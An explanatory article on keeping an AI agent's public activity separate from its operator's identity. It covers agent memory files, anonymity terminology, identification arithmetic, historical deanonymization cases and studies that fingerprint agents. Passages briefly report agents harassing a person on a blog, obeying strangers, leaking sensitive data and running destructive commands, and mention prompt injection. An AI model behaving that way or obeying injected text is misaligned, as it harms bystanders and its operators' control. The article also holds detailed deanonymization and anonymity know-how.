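# Can an AI agent's public activity be kept separate from its operator's identity?

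## What does it mean to separate an agent from its operator, and who might connect them?

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions, such as posting, browsing or buying, with little step-by-step direction. Its operator is the person who sets it up and on whose behalf it acts. Some agents work where strangers can see them, posting on social sites, proposing changes to open-source software, answering email and placing orders. Some operators put their own names to this activity. Others give the agent a persona, meaning a public identity with its own name, accounts and history, and try to keep it separate from their own identity. This is called compartmentalization.

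Suppose an operator wants to stay anonymous while running an agent that fixes errors in open-source mapping software and blogs about the work. The operator opens an email address for the agent, registers an account with it on a code-hosting site such as GitHub, and rents a virtual machine (a computer simulated on a hosting company's hardware) for the agent to run on. A visitor to the agent's profile sees an invented name, a list of code changes and a blog. Could that visitor, or anyone else, work out who the operator is?

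Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) built a similar setup for their laboratory study, *Agents of Chaos*, though they had no operator to hide. They put each agent on its own rented virtual machine, connected it to the chat service Discord, and had it set up its own account with the email provider ProtonMail, which took a lot of human help. Such help is a risk for an operator who does want to hide, because each step a person takes for the agent leaves a trace of the machine and connection that person used.

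### How an agent framework stores a persona and a memory

A language model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. A framework is the software around the model that gives it memory, tools and a schedule. Shapira and colleagues used OpenClaw, an open-source framework that people run on their own computers or on rented ones. When a session starts, OpenClaw copies a set of text files into the model's context, the text the model works from. The project's documentation page *Agent workspace* lists these files. SOUL.md sets the agent's persona, including its tone and boundaries. USER.md describes the operator's preferences, way of communicating, relationships and current projects. The agent also keeps a dated log for each day and a long-term memory file, MEMORY.md, and it can rewrite any of these files. Its tools let it run commands, browse the web and open files. They start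 in the folder that holds the agent's notes, but they can reach the rest of the machine unless the operator turns on a restriction called sandboxing. Passwords and access tokens are in a different folder. The framework also starts the agent on a schedule. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, a new installation creates a job named "Proactive check" that runs every 30 minutes, replacing a checklist file that earlier versions used.

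By default, USER.md loads in every session. MEMORY.md loads only in the agent's main, private conversation, but the half-hourly check runs in that conversation too. So when an agent starts up on schedule and writes a public post, its notes about the operator may be in the context. One version of OpenClaw's default instructions also has the agent check the operator's email and calendar, and lets it upload its own changes to a code repository without asking. The documentation recommends a private repository for the agent's notes.

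### Accounts, machines and information

"Separate" can mean three different things here, and an operator can have any one of them without the others.

Separating accounts and credentials means giving the agent an email address, site registrations, passwords and access keys that belong only to it, with no recovery address or phone number that leads back to the operator. Separating machines and networks means running the agent on a computer and an internet connection that the operator uses for nothing else. Separating information means the agent has no access to its operator's identity or to anything that would help someone discover it.

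A burner account, opened for limited use and without visible ties to its user's other accounts, separates only the accounts. If the operator of the mapping agent opens a burner account and then runs the agent on a home laptop, the code-hosting site receives the home's network address with every request, and the agent can read whatever is on the disk. Renting a machine removes both problems, but it doesn't help if the operator has written their name, employer and home town in a USER.md file.

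Information is the hardest of these to keep separate, because it builds up without anyone deciding that it should. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an OpenClaw agent picks up context from the subjects its operator asks about, the phrasing of instructions, the corrections to drafts, the kinds of tasks it gets and any documents it can open. People often use the same agent for private errands and public posting, so it may already hold a lot of information about them when it posts. Shapira and colleagues point out that an operator who runs the agent on a rented machine can grant access service by service, for instance letting it read a calendar but not change it. This limits what the agent can learn from documents, but not from what the operator types. Withholding information can also make an agent less useful. An agent can fix mapping software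 without knowing anything about its operator, but one that buys shoes needs a size and a delivery address.

### Reasons to separate, and reasons to want a trace

Much of the advice to separate an agent from its operator is about security rather than anonymity. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) tells organizations to treat the framework as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials". An attacker can plant instructions in a web page or post that the agent reads (indirect prompt injection), or publish malware as an add-on that the agent installs. At minimum, Microsoft recommends a dedicated virtual machine or physical device, accounts and tokens used only by the agent, and data that is not sensitive. These are the same three separations, used here to limit damage. An intruder who takes over the agent gets the agent's accounts and little else. A company can follow all of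 this advice and still put its name on the agent's profile.

Hiding the operator requires further reasons, mostly the same ones people have long had for writing under a false name. An operator may have a stalker, or an employer who dislikes the cause the agent works for, or may want to keep a hobby out of search results for their name.

People harmed by an agent have reasons to trace it to its operator. After an agent called MJ Rathbun attacked him on its blog, Scott Shambaugh argued in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that harassment by agent is easy to produce and hard to trace. A buyer cheated by a fake shop needs somebody to pursue. Agents can also do harm that nobody intended. During two weeks of testing, Shapira and colleagues saw agents obey strangers, disclose sensitive information and run destructive commands. An agent cannot pay damages, so the injured party has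 to find a person or a company that can be held liable.

### Anonymity, pseudonymity and unlinkability

The standard vocabulary for this topic comes from Pfitzmann and Hansen's *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* (2010). They define each privacy property from the perspective of an attacker, meaning anyone who works against that property. The word carries no moral judgment, so a police officer with a warrant counts as an attacker.

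A person is anonymous when an attacker cannot sufficiently identify them within a set of people, called the anonymity set. For an agent, this set is everyone who could be operating the account, given the available evidence. Two items, such as two accounts or an account and a named person, are unlinkable when the attacker cannot sufficiently tell whether they are related. Both definitions include "sufficiently" because anonymity and unlinkability come in degrees.

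Pseudonymity is the use of a pseudonym, which is any identifier other than a real name. Pfitzmann and Hansen stress that the term describes a mechanism, not how well it works. The mapping agent's operator is pseudonymous from the day the account opens, but whether the operator is also anonymous depends on the observer.

Attackers do not normally forget what they learn, so an anonymity set can shrink but can hardly ever grow. Even a large set does little to protect someone who stands out in it. If ten thousand people could have written a post but one of them wrote the software it discusses, that person is the likely suspect. Pseudonyms also become less protective with use. Pfitzmann and Hansen warn that a pseudonym used for many kinds of activity can, after a while, become a stand-in for the person. An agent that codes, blogs and answers mail under one name for a year is moving toward that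 point, and faster than a human would if it produces more text.

Their basic definitions assume that the attacker learns nothing from the content of messages, though they drop this assumption when they discuss identity. The assumption is a natural starting point for designing a network, but it leaves out the words that make up most of the mapping agent's output.

### Four observers

Since anonymity is relative to the attacker, "does it hold?" has no single answer. Four observers cover most of the cases.

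The weakest observer is someone who reads the agent's public posts, such as a curious stranger, a journalist or an angry former colleague. This reader sees what the agent publishes and when, and can use search engines and language models to analyze it, but has no access to logs. Protection against this reader depends mostly on separation of information, because a slip in a blog post can reveal the operator however carefully they chose the machine.

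The website an agent uses might also connect it to its operator. Besides the public posts, the code-hosting site has access to the network address behind each request, the registration details, and any private messages, and it can compare the agent's account with every other account on the site. Some sites ask operators to link themselves to their agents. Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in January 2026, verifies operators through their Twitter/X accounts and shows the connection publicly. Luo and colleagues found linked accounts for 84.9% of the agents that had posted there in its first week.

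The companies that supply the agent's model, hosting and payments see even more, though each sees different information. A provider that runs the model on its own servers receives the context with each request, including the persona file and whatever USER.md contains about the operator. An operator can avoid that by running a downloadable model at home, with some loss of quality. The hosting company knows who rents each machine and the card company knows who pays, so the operator of the mapping agent may never have been anonymous to them. Pfitzmann and Hansen give a bank account as an example of such a pseudonym, because the holder's identity is not public but the bank can always look it up.

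The last party that might connect an agent to its operator is an authority that can compel records, such as a court or the police. It can demand the registration address from the code-hosting site, login records from the email provider and the invoice from the hosting company, then trace them to a name without inferring anything from prose style. It might still fail to identify the operator if nobody kept a necessary record, a company is outside its jurisdiction, or the case is too small to justify the effort.

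This ranking is only rough, because anonymity depends on what the attacker already knew as well as on what the agent reveals. An ex-colleague who reads the blog may recognize the operator by a pet theory that would be no use to a website. Observers can also gain each other's powers. If a thief publishes a website's user database, anyone who reads public posts can also see some of what the website could see, about old activity as well as new.

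### The arithmetic of identification

An observer needs about 33 bits of information to single out one person from everyone on Earth, where each bit halves the number of candidates. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the world's population at 8.2 billion in July 2026, and the base-2 logarithm of 8.2 billion is 32.9.

A primer from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, explains how to measure the information a single fact gives about someone's identity. Learning a fact that is true of a share p of all people gives −log₂ p bits. A birthday, shared by 1 person in 365, gives 8.51 bits, and a star sign, shared by 1 in 12, gives 3.58.

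Now let the mapping agent's posts reveal three facts about its operator. One holds for 1 person in 10,000 (13.3 bits) and the other two for 1 in 1,000 each (10.0 bits apiece). If the facts are independent, the bits add up to 33.2, and the expected number of people on Earth who fit all three by chance is

8,200,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 0.82.

Three facts that each look harmless leave an expected 0.82 matches, which is not yet proof of who the operator is. The description is of the operator, so 0.82 is roughly the number of other people an observer should expect to fit it, and the chance that no one else does is about 44%. Adding another independent fact that holds for 1 person in 100 raises that chance to more than 99%.

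Facts about a person are seldom independent, however. In EFF's example, a star sign adds no information for someone who already knows the birthday, and "Capricorn" adds 1.63 bits instead of 3.58 for someone who knows only that the birthday falls in December. Similarly, people who work on mapping software are far more likely than others to have studied geography. If 1 in 10 of them studied it, instead of 1 in 1,000, that fact adds 3.3 bits instead of 10, and the expected number of matches rises from 0.82 to 82. Dependence can also make the operator easier to identify, because two traits that rarely occur together, such as a career in deep-sea welding and a love of Latin verse, add more bits than the sum of their separate values.

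The 33 bits are therefore more useful as a way of thinking than as a forecast. In *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) found that their two-parameter model predicted identification success far better than rules of thumb based on entropy, the average number of bits. They also link success to the size of the anonymity set. If four records look the same, an attacker who picks one has a 25% chance of being right. Averaging this chance over everyone gives the share of people a technique identifies correctly, which falls as the pool grows. In their example, a technique that correctly identifies 99% of people in a pool of 100 and 80% in a pool of 1,000 would identify about 21% in a pool of 10,000.

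An observer rarely has to search the whole world's population, though. Luo and colleagues report that 20,894 agents had posted on Moltbook by February 2, 2026. An observer who knows only that the person they want runs one of those agents needs at most about 14 more bits of information to identify that person. Ordinary facts can single out most people in a pool of moderate size. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (2019) reports that in a US dataset of 3 million people, the combination of date of birth, area of residence, marital status and gender was unique for 78.7%.

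### Precision and recall

An observer who names an agent's operator may be wrong, so any measurement of an attack needs both precision and recall. Precision is the share of the attacker's guesses that are right. Recall is the share of findable targets that the attacker correctly identifies. An attacker can usually raise precision by not guessing in doubtful cases, but this lowers recall.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent with web search could identify 338 users of the forum Hacker News from summaries of their posts. The users had all linked their LinkedIn profiles, but the researchers removed direct identifiers from the summaries. The agent named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for 86. When it gave a name, it was right 90% of the time (precision), and it correctly identified 67% of all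 the users (recall). These users had never tried to hide their identities, and Lermen and colleagues say that most pseudonymous accounts would be harder to identify.

Each of the 338 also had a real identity that the search could find. Precision drops quickly when many operators are missing from the pool being searched. For example, an attacker might try to identify the operators of 10,000 agents using a list of suspects that includes only 100 of those operators. If the attacker did as well as in the experiment, finding 67% of the operators on the list and naming a wrong person in about 7% of all cases, the search would produce 67 correct names and roughly 740 false ones. Only about 8% of the names would be correct.

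## How have people's separate identities been exposed in the past?

The Hacker News users Lermen and colleagues set out to identify had never tried to hide. Other people have tried, some for years and with a prison sentence at stake, and court papers and news reports describe how a number of them failed. These people opened their accounts and wrote their posts themselves, without an AI agent, so their cases show the risks an operator runs before the agent has done anything.

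### Old names and addresses

Ross Ulbricht opened Silk Road, an online market mostly for illegal drugs, in 2011 and ran it until his arrest in October 2013. *United States of America v. Ulbricht* (Lynch, 2017) quotes a 2009 email in which he imagined "an online storefront that couldn't be traced back to [him]". Visitors reached the site through Tor, a network that passes traffic through a chain of relays so that the receiving end cannot see where it came from. Customers paid in Bitcoin. From January 2012 Ulbricht ran the site under the name Dread Pirate Roberts.

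Some of this separation worked well. In September 2013 the FBI asked for a warrant to search a rented server that held Silk Road's backups, having found its address in a script on the main server. According to the agent's affidavit in *Search and Seizure Warrant*, from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, the hosting company did not ask customers for verified identification. This customer had paid in Bitcoin and contacted support only through Tor. The company could give the FBI the server's contents but not the customer's verified name.

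Ulbricht's name came from a much older post. Alford, an investigator at the US tax authority, ran date-limited Google searches for early mentions of Silk Road. Business Insider's *How an IRS agent discovered the identity of the Silk Road kingpin* reports that in late May 2013 he found a chat-room message from just before the market opened, in which someone called "altoid" asked whether anyone had seen it yet. Alford suspected that anyone who mentioned the site so early had helped create it, so he read everything else altoid had written. In one message, altoid had asked for programming help and given a Gmail address made up of Ulbricht's full name. Altoid had apparently deleted that message, but another user's reply had preserved it, according to a New York Times passage that emptywheel reproduces. The criminal complaint, as summarized in Techdirt's *FBI's Case Against Silk Road Boss Is A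 Fascinating Read*, cites a job advertisement by altoid with the same address.

The username "altoid" connected the post promoting Silk Road, which did not name Ulbricht, to a message that did, and that link was enough to make him a suspect.

Ulbricht made a similar mistake on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Under his own name, he asked how to connect to a Tor hidden service (a website that only Tor users can reach), then changed the account name to "Frosty". The change hid his name from other readers, but the site still had it on record, and The Register (2013) reported that the FBI obtained it with a subpoena.

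AlphaBay, a later market that the FBI's acting director said was roughly ten times the size of Silk Road, had the same weakness. Vice's *Alleged Dark Web Kingpin Doxed Himself With His Personal Hotmail Address* quotes the US government's forfeiture complaint against the alleged administrator, Alexandre Cazes. In December 2014, the headers of AlphaBay's welcome and password-recovery emails contained his personal Hotmail address. Investigators learned of this two years later. They also found a 2008 post on a technology forum by someone called "Alpha02", the name that AlphaBay's administrator later used. The post included the same Hotmail address and the name Alexandre Cazes. Cazes died in a Bangkok jail in July 2017, before any trial, so no court tested these allegations.

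Cazes's forum post was about six years older than the market it helped to expose, and altoid posted the question before Silk Road had customers. People choose usernames and email addresses long before they have a reason to hide, and being careful later doesn't remove the old posts. An operator who sets up a completely separate agent today may have asked for help with the same unusual project last year, under a username they have had since school.

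### The single lapse

Hector Monsegur, who led the hacking group LulzSec under the name "Sabu", is the usual example of someone exposed by one mistake. The Register's *The 'one tiny slip'* (2012) repeats a Fox News report that he always hid his network address behind other computers except once, when he logged in to a chat server. Neumeister and Satter's *Hackers busted after one becomes FBI informant* (2012) gives a slightly different account, in which he posted something online without hiding his address and somebody tipped off the authorities.

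Monsegur disputes this. According to an editor's note in The Register's article, he says he always connected through hacked machines and never revealed his home address. He says that someone had published his personal details on a chat network years earlier and that the FBI eventually got a copy. If he is right, an old trace that he could not remove exposed him, as happened to Ulbricht and Cazes. In either version, a single event was enough to expose him, and being careful afterwards did not help.

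His exposure also put people who had trusted him at risk, however well they had separated their own identities. The FBI raided his flat on June 7, 2011, and he agreed to cooperate. For months he kept up his usual online presence while the FBI watched, and the authorities built a case against five alleged associates. Ulbricht's secret also depended on other people. He told a confidant in December 2011 that two people knew of his role but believed he had since sold the site. One of them, a friend who had helped with the programming, testified for the prosecution.

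### Too few people to hide among

In December 2013, Harvard student Eldo Kim emailed the university a bomb threat to avoid a final exam. He used an anonymous email account and connected through Tor, and nobody traced the message back through Tor's relays.

Nobody had to break Tor to identify Kim as the sender of the emailed threats to Harvard. The list of Tor exit nodes, the last relays in Tor connections, is public, so an address from that list in an email's headers shows that the sender used Tor. Slate (2013) presumes that the headers of Kim's emails contained such addresses. It considers the crucial sentence of the FBI affidavit to be Harvard's report that Kim had used Tor on the campus wireless network in the hours before the threats arrived. Schneier (2013), in *Tor User Identified by FBI*, infers from the criminal complaint that the FBI got a list of Harvard users who had connected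 to Tor and went through them one by one. Kim confessed to sending the threats.

Tor hid which website Kim was using, but the campus network could still detect that he was using Tor. Tor has users all over the world, and thousands of people had a reason to care about Harvard's exams, so either group alone would have made a large anonymity set. The investigators looked for people in both groups. In an invented example where 20,000 people use the campus network and 10 of them connected to Tor that morning, learning that the sender is one of those 10 gives about 11 bits of identifying information, a third of what it takes to single out one person on Earth.

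The list alone could not prove who sent the threat, and if the sender had been off campus, everyone on it would have been innocent. Kim's confession confirmed that he sent it. Schneier says rare security tools have a general problem, because using one makes a person a likely suspect. An operator who runs an agent through an obscure privacy service could stand out in the same way.

### Friends, family and phone numbers

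James Comey, then director of the FBI, mentioned at a dinner in March 2017 that he was on Twitter and had an Instagram account with nine followers, all close relatives except one daughter's boyfriend. A reporter, Ashley Feinberg, found both accounts in about four hours and described the steps in an article for Gizmodo (2017).

She started with Comey's son, a college basketball player, and found his Instagram account through a comment on a sports photo. The account was private, but when she asked to follow it, Instagram suggested other accounts. Quartz's *The simple trick that exposed the FBI director's secret Instagram account* explains that Instagram picked these from accounts that the son followed or that followed him. Several belonged to people named Comey. Two had neither a real name nor a photo, and only one of those had close to nine followers. It was called "reinholdniebuhr", after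 the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, whom Comey had written about in his senior thesis.

Only seven Twitter accounts used some version of that name. One of them, @projectexile7, had a single follower, a personal friend of Comey's. Project Exile was a federal program that Comey had helped develop as a prosecutor. The account mostly followed reporters, news outlets and official accounts, but it also followed the news service of his old college. Feinberg wrote that none of this was definitive proof. Michigan Public (2017) reported that Comey confirmed in October 2017 that the account was his.

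In 2017, the journalist Ashley Feinberg found the private Instagram account of James Comey, then the FBI director. His privacy settings kept her from seeing his photos, but Instagram was showing his relatives' connections to strangers. She identified the account through those connections and through names he had taken from his own life. Operators usually choose their agents' names, so those names could help identify them in the same way.

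In May 2018 the sports site The Ringer connected five Twitter accounts to Bryan Colangelo, who ran basketball operations for the Philadelphia 76ers. Some of the accounts had insulted the team's players and defended Colangelo's decisions. The club opened a formal investigation (Jenkins, 2018, *Philadelphia 76ers Investigating GM Bryan Colangelo After Report of Fake Twitter Accounts*). According to Hoops Rumors, Colangelo admitted to one account, which never tweeted, and denied running the others.

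Bellingcat's *Colangelo's Sock Puppets* (2018) sets out the evidence linking five Twitter accounts to Colangelo. One account followed several of his son's college teammates and a former coach from his son's high school. All five followed an account in the name of Colangelo's former agent, which had tweeted twice and had only 84 followers. The Ringer asked the club about just two of the five accounts, and the other three went private immediately afterwards, which suggested that the accounts were connected.

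Then fans tried Twitter's password-reset page, which at the time showed part of the phone number and email address behind an account. The account Colangelo had admitted to had a phone number ending in 75, like his own. Three other accounts had numbers ending in 91, like his wife's.

If final digits are random, three unrelated phone numbers would end in the same two digits only once in 10,000 times, so the accounts very probably belonged together. The match with Colangelo's wife's phone is weaker evidence, since 1 number in 100 ends in 91. But only a handful of people would both defend Colangelo and follow his son's teammates, so the match still points fairly clearly to her. Bellingcat thought she was more likely than her husband to have run the accounts, and the club, which was still investigating, had also begun to look at her.

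People can still be identified after opening a new account if they connect it to the same contacts. Bellingcat also describes a separatist fighter in eastern Ukraine who used a series of profiles on the social network VKontakte. Each time he made a new account, he immediately added his wife and sister as friends.

### Confirming a suspicion

Most of these links produced a suspect, and investigators then had to check whether they had the right person. Lynch records that early in the Silk Road case, federal investigators in Maryland looked into two other men, Anand Athavale and Mark Karpeles, and later dropped both theories. A corrupt drug-enforcement agent tried to blackmail Dread Pirate Roberts for $250,000 by threatening to reveal that he was Athavale, a threat Ulbricht called "bogus". In the LulzSec case, a hacker known as The Jester named an innocent Portuguese web designer as Sabu and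 later apologized.

To confirm that they had the right man, the investigators compared his activity with the persona's. In September 2013, when Ulbricht was already a prime suspect, court orders let them record which network addresses his home router exchanged traffic with, but not the content. On October 1, agents watched him walk into a San Francisco library, and a few minutes later Dread Pirate Roberts appeared in the staff chat. An undercover agent posing as site staff asked him to look at some flagged messages so that he would have to log in to the market as well. Agents arrested him with the chat open on his screen. Lawfare's *Cybercrime Roundup* reports that in Cazes's case, the authorities caused an outage at AlphaBay, and the Thai police found him logged in as "Admin" to restart it.

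At trial, prosecutors also compared Dread Pirate Roberts's travels with Ulbricht's. Dread Pirate Roberts had told a contact in January 2012 that he was in Thailand, and Ulbricht's Facebook page had an album titled "Thailand, February 2012".

This kind of test works less well on an agent. Dread Pirate Roberts could only answer when Ulbricht was at a keyboard, whereas an agent on a rented machine can answer while its operator is asleep. But someone still has to log in occasionally to fix or pay for things, and an observer who can break something can choose when that person has to log in.

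### Why one lapse is enough

The operator has to keep the identities apart every time, and an observer needs only one link. To see how quickly the risk builds up, suppose that each public action has the same small probability p of exposing the operator. The chance that one action exposes nothing is 1 − p. If the actions are independent, the chance that N of them in a row expose nothing is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so the chance of at least one exposure is

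1 − (1 − p)^N.

The table uses p = 0.001, or one exposure per thousand actions on average. This value is illustrative, not measured. The last two columns compare a person who posts twice a day with an agent that acts every half hour, the default interval for OpenClaw's scheduled check.

| Actions | Chance of at least one exposure | Person, two a day | Agent, one every half hour |
|---|---|---|---|
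| 50 | 4.9% | 25 days | 1 day |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 500 days | 3 weeks |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | nearly 7 years | 15 weeks |

To keep the risk below 5% over 5,000 actions, the operator would need a p of about 1 in 100,000.

Independence means that whether one action exposes the operator doesn't affect whether the next one does, but real mistakes often come in groups. The Hotmail address in AlphaBay's emails was a single mistake that the site's software kept repeating. In the extreme case, 1 operator in 1,000 has a faulty setup that leaks with every action, and the other 999 never leak. The average risk per action is still 0.001, but only 0.1% of operators are ever exposed, however many actions they take. So the formula overstates the danger when the main risk is a bad setup, and fits better when each new post is another chance to say too much. It also leaves out gradual exposure, in which no single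 post identifies the operator but several together do.

A link between two identities exposes a person only once somebody finds it, which can take years. Altoid's posts were more than two years old when Alford read them. In the formula, p must therefore be the chance that an action leaves a link that someone eventually finds, and better search tools can raise p for posts that are already public.

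Ulbricht noticed some of his own mistakes, though he deleted a message and renamed an account too late. But an agent can act thousands of times while its operator is not watching, so the operator may not learn of a mistake until other people have saved a copy.

### The cases nobody hears about

These stories don't show that separation usually fails, because a separate identity that holds never becomes a story about its owner. If ten people are exposed out of twelve who tried to hide, the failure rate is 83%. If ten thousand tried, it is 0.1%, but the ten news reports would be the same. Successes are visible only in unusual cases, such as Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, whom people have tried to identify by writing style and other means.

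The people in these cases also had unusual opponents. Federal agencies spent years investigating Silk Road, and the director of the FBI had practically challenged reporters to find him. Someone who runs a gardening blog under a false name to avoid a former partner may have only one person looking for them, but that person already knows them well.

Some exposures never become public. A colleague may recognize who writes an anonymous blog and never mention it, and an investigator may drop a case after learning the name. Even in public cases, officials or reporters choose which explanation to give, which is how Monsegur's disputed login became a standard warning. Small, vivid mistakes make better stories than slow matching of records, so they are probably overrepresented in published accounts.

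These cases are good evidence of how separation fails, and almost no evidence of how often.

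## Do separate accounts and credentials hide the operator from websites and service providers?

Separate accounts can hide an operator well from people who only read the agent's posts, but much less well from the companies that host the agent, supply its model and take payment for it. Stack Overflow still had Ross Ulbricht's name on record after he changed it to "Frosty", and Twitter had the phone numbers behind the accounts that fans connected to Bryan Colangelo and his wife. An agent's own accounts leave the same kinds of records, and running the agent creates several more.

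### What each company records

A website receives the network address behind each request, along with headers, which are short lines of text that usually identify the browser, operating system and preferred language. A script on the page can collect more, such as the screen size, time zone, installed fonts and number of processor cores. The headers and script data together make up a browser fingerprint. The site can also log the time of every request. For each account, it stores an email address, a sign-in history and often a recovery phone number.

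A code host gets all of this, plus the labels attached to the agent's work. Most software projects use Git, a program that keeps every saved version of the code. Each saved change, called a commit, contains a name, an email address and a time with its offset from Universal Time (UTC). Git normally takes the name and email address from settings on the machine. If the mapping agent runs on a laptop where its operator already uses Git, its first commit may contain the operator's name. Anyone who downloads a public repository also gets these labels, so here even the weakest observer can see a technical record.

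The UTC offset alone can narrow the search for the operator. Nepal is the only country on UTC+5:45, and about 30 million people live there. If the offset reflects where the operator lives, it gives about 8 of the 33 bits needed to single out one person. On a rented server, it may reflect only the server's settings.

The agent's suppliers have other records:

| Company | What it can have on record | Route to a legal name |
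|---|---|---|
| Website or code host | Network addresses, browser details, sign-in times, recovery email and phone | Through the recovery details or the network address |
| Email provider | The same, plus messages and notices from every site where the agent registered | Through the recovery details |
| Model provider | Billing details, keys, times of use, and the text of requests for as long as it keeps them | Through the payment, or in the text itself |
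| Hosting company | Billing details, and which customer had which machine and address at what time | Through the payment |
| Phone company | The subscriber behind a number, and call and message records | Direct, where customers must register |
| Bank or card company | Legal name, and the date, amount and recipient of each payment | Direct |

Many of these companies accept an invented name, but a card payment makes it possible to trace a legal name, even if the company paid never does so.

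### How a shared detail joins two personas

Suppose an operator runs two agents. Tessel fixes mapping software and Marrowby reviews recipes. They have different names, email addresses and machines, and they never mention each other. The operator also has a personal website under their own name. The records look like this:

| | Tessel | Marrowby | Personal website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name on the account | Tessel | Marrowby | The operator's own |
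| Recovery number at the email provider | ends in 4417 | ends in 4417 | none |
| Card at the hosting company | card A | card B | card B |

The email provider can tell that Tessel and Marrowby are connected because both accounts have the same recovery number, but it may not know whose number it is. The hosting company can tell that whoever pays for Marrowby also pays for the personal website, but its records show no connection to Tessel. Anyone who obtains both sets of records can trace Tessel to the operator through Marrowby, even though Tessel's accounts share no details with the operator's own.

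Every additional account can create a connection between accounts that the operator meant to keep apart. Three accounts form 3 pairs and ten form 45. A match in any pair can join two groups of accounts.

A full phone number is much better evidence than the last two digits, which Twitter's password-reset page showed. It can still mislead, since a couple may share a number and phone companies reassign old ones. A shared network address is weaker evidence still, because it may belong to one household or to thousands of a mobile network's customers.

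### Records that only agents create

A person who posts under a false name needs little more than a browser and an account. An agent also needs a model, keys to its tools, a machine that stays on and usually a schedule.

The model provider is in the best position to identify an operator. If the model runs on the provider's servers, the provider links the agent's notes and drafts to an API key, a secret string that identifies which customer to bill. If Tessel and Marrowby use the same key, a single customer account connects them. An operator can spread the work over several providers, as the operator of MJ Rathbun did, but each provider still has an account linked to its share of the work.

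Agents that control a browser may also send screenshots. According to a court opinion quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. A screenshot of a shopping site can easily include the customer's name and delivery address.

Search services, mail services and other tools issue API keys too. A key doesn't contain the operator's name, but the company that issued it can look up the account. If an agent pastes a key into a public post, that company can link the post to the operator's billing record.

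Agent frameworks also commonly save session logs of each instruction, tool call and reply to disk, next to the agent's memory files. The company that hosted Silk Road's backups had no verified customer name to give the FBI, but investigators with a similar warrant for an agent's rented machine might find the operator's name in its files, such as USER.md.

People's posting times can suggest when they sleep and where they live, and an agent that acts every half hour, day and night, reveals less of this. But its activity can still link it to another agent on the same machine, because both stop whenever the machine restarts or loses its connection. Suppose each agent misses 1 in 100 of its half-hourly checks. Over 30 days, or 1,440 checks, two unrelated agents would miss the same check about 0.14 times on average, while two on the same machine could share all 14 or so of their missed checks.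 A website that hosts both could notice this, but it would first have to rule out a failure at a model provider or hosting company, which would stop many unrelated agents at once.

### Recognizing the software is not recognizing the operator

In 2026 several groups tested whether a website can identify an agent's type from how the agent connects and behaves. Their results are impressive, but none of the groups tried to identify the agent's operator.

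For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website where visitors could book a flight, shop and reply in a forum. They sent seven browsing agents through it 1,000 times each, and 56 students did the same tasks. They measured how well visitors could be told apart with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Browser fingerprints alone gave an F1 of 0.82, typing, scrolling and mouse movements gave 0.999, and combining all of these gave a perfect score. The agents' pointers jumped to the place they clicked without crossing the page, and ChatGPT Agent pasted text with the Windows shortcut even when it reported running on a Mac.

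Wang and colleagues' classifier scored lower on a task it had not seen in training. Its F1 scores were 0.63 to 0.80 using behavior alone and 0.93 to 0.97 using behavior plus browser fingerprints. Visitors to an ordinary website won't all book the same flight, so these lower scores are probably closer to what such a site could achieve.

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, also logged the technical details of each connection, such as the order in which a browser lists the encryption methods it supports. They ran six agent systems 30 times each and compared them with 30 people and three conventional web crawlers. They told the agents and people apart every time by their behavior. Connection details alone did not reliably distinguish Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's agents from one another, as they looked almost identical at that level. The researchers did not test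 newer versions of the agents, and they expect accuracy to fall as the software changes.

An agent's actions can also reveal which model it uses. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) connected 14 models to a browser through the same control software and gave them question-answering tasks on Wikipedia and shopping tasks on Amazon. A classifier identified individual models from the type and timing of their actions, with F1 scores between 45% and 96%, compared with about 7% for guessing. Random delays made the classifier less accurate until the researchers retrained it on delayed sessions. Changing the control software was a bigger obstacle, reducing accuracy nearly to chance unless the training data included sessions from both programs.

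None of this singles out a person. Recognizing which of 14 equally common models an agent uses gives 3.8 bits of information. If those models were equally common among the 20,894 agents that Luo and colleagues counted on Moltbook, a site that recognized the model perfectly would still have about 1,500 candidates. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their method would treat two agents with identical software and decision-making as the same system, so a thousand operators of one popular product would form one group. Rare software is riskier because fewer operators share it, as with Tor at Harvard. If only three agents on a site use a homemade framework, recognizing it leaves three candidates.

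However, an agent that runs on the operator's computer can reveal details of that computer to websites. In Wang and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and the open-source Browser Use all produced the same fingerprint on the same Mac, because they reported the Mac's own characteristics. Manus, which runs on its vendor's computers, nearly always reported a small Linux machine set to UTC. A hosted agent's fingerprint therefore mostly describes the vendor's equipment, while a local agent's describes a computer that the operator may also use in person. A shop could in principle notice that an agent's account and a named customer's account share a fingerprint and a home network address. Wang and colleagues did not test this, and different people with the same laptop model could have matching fingerprints.

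There is also good evidence that websites can recognize individual people by their browsing. Kang and colleagues cite a study by Crichton and colleagues that followed more than 150,000 people for two years. Combining browsing behavior with browser fingerprints made it possible to identify users among 100,000 with an F1 score of 0.869. An agent that runs errands for someone might pick up some of that person's habits, such as which shops they use and in what order. The three agent studies could not have detected this because the researchers wrote the agents' instructions themselves.

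### What encrypted traffic reveals

An internet provider, an employer or a campus network usually can't read the encrypted traffic between an operator and an agent, but it can record the size, direction and timing of each data packet. A website's owner can see the agent's activity and would have to work out who operates it, whereas an internet provider already knows its subscriber and might learn from these records what the subscriber's agent is doing.

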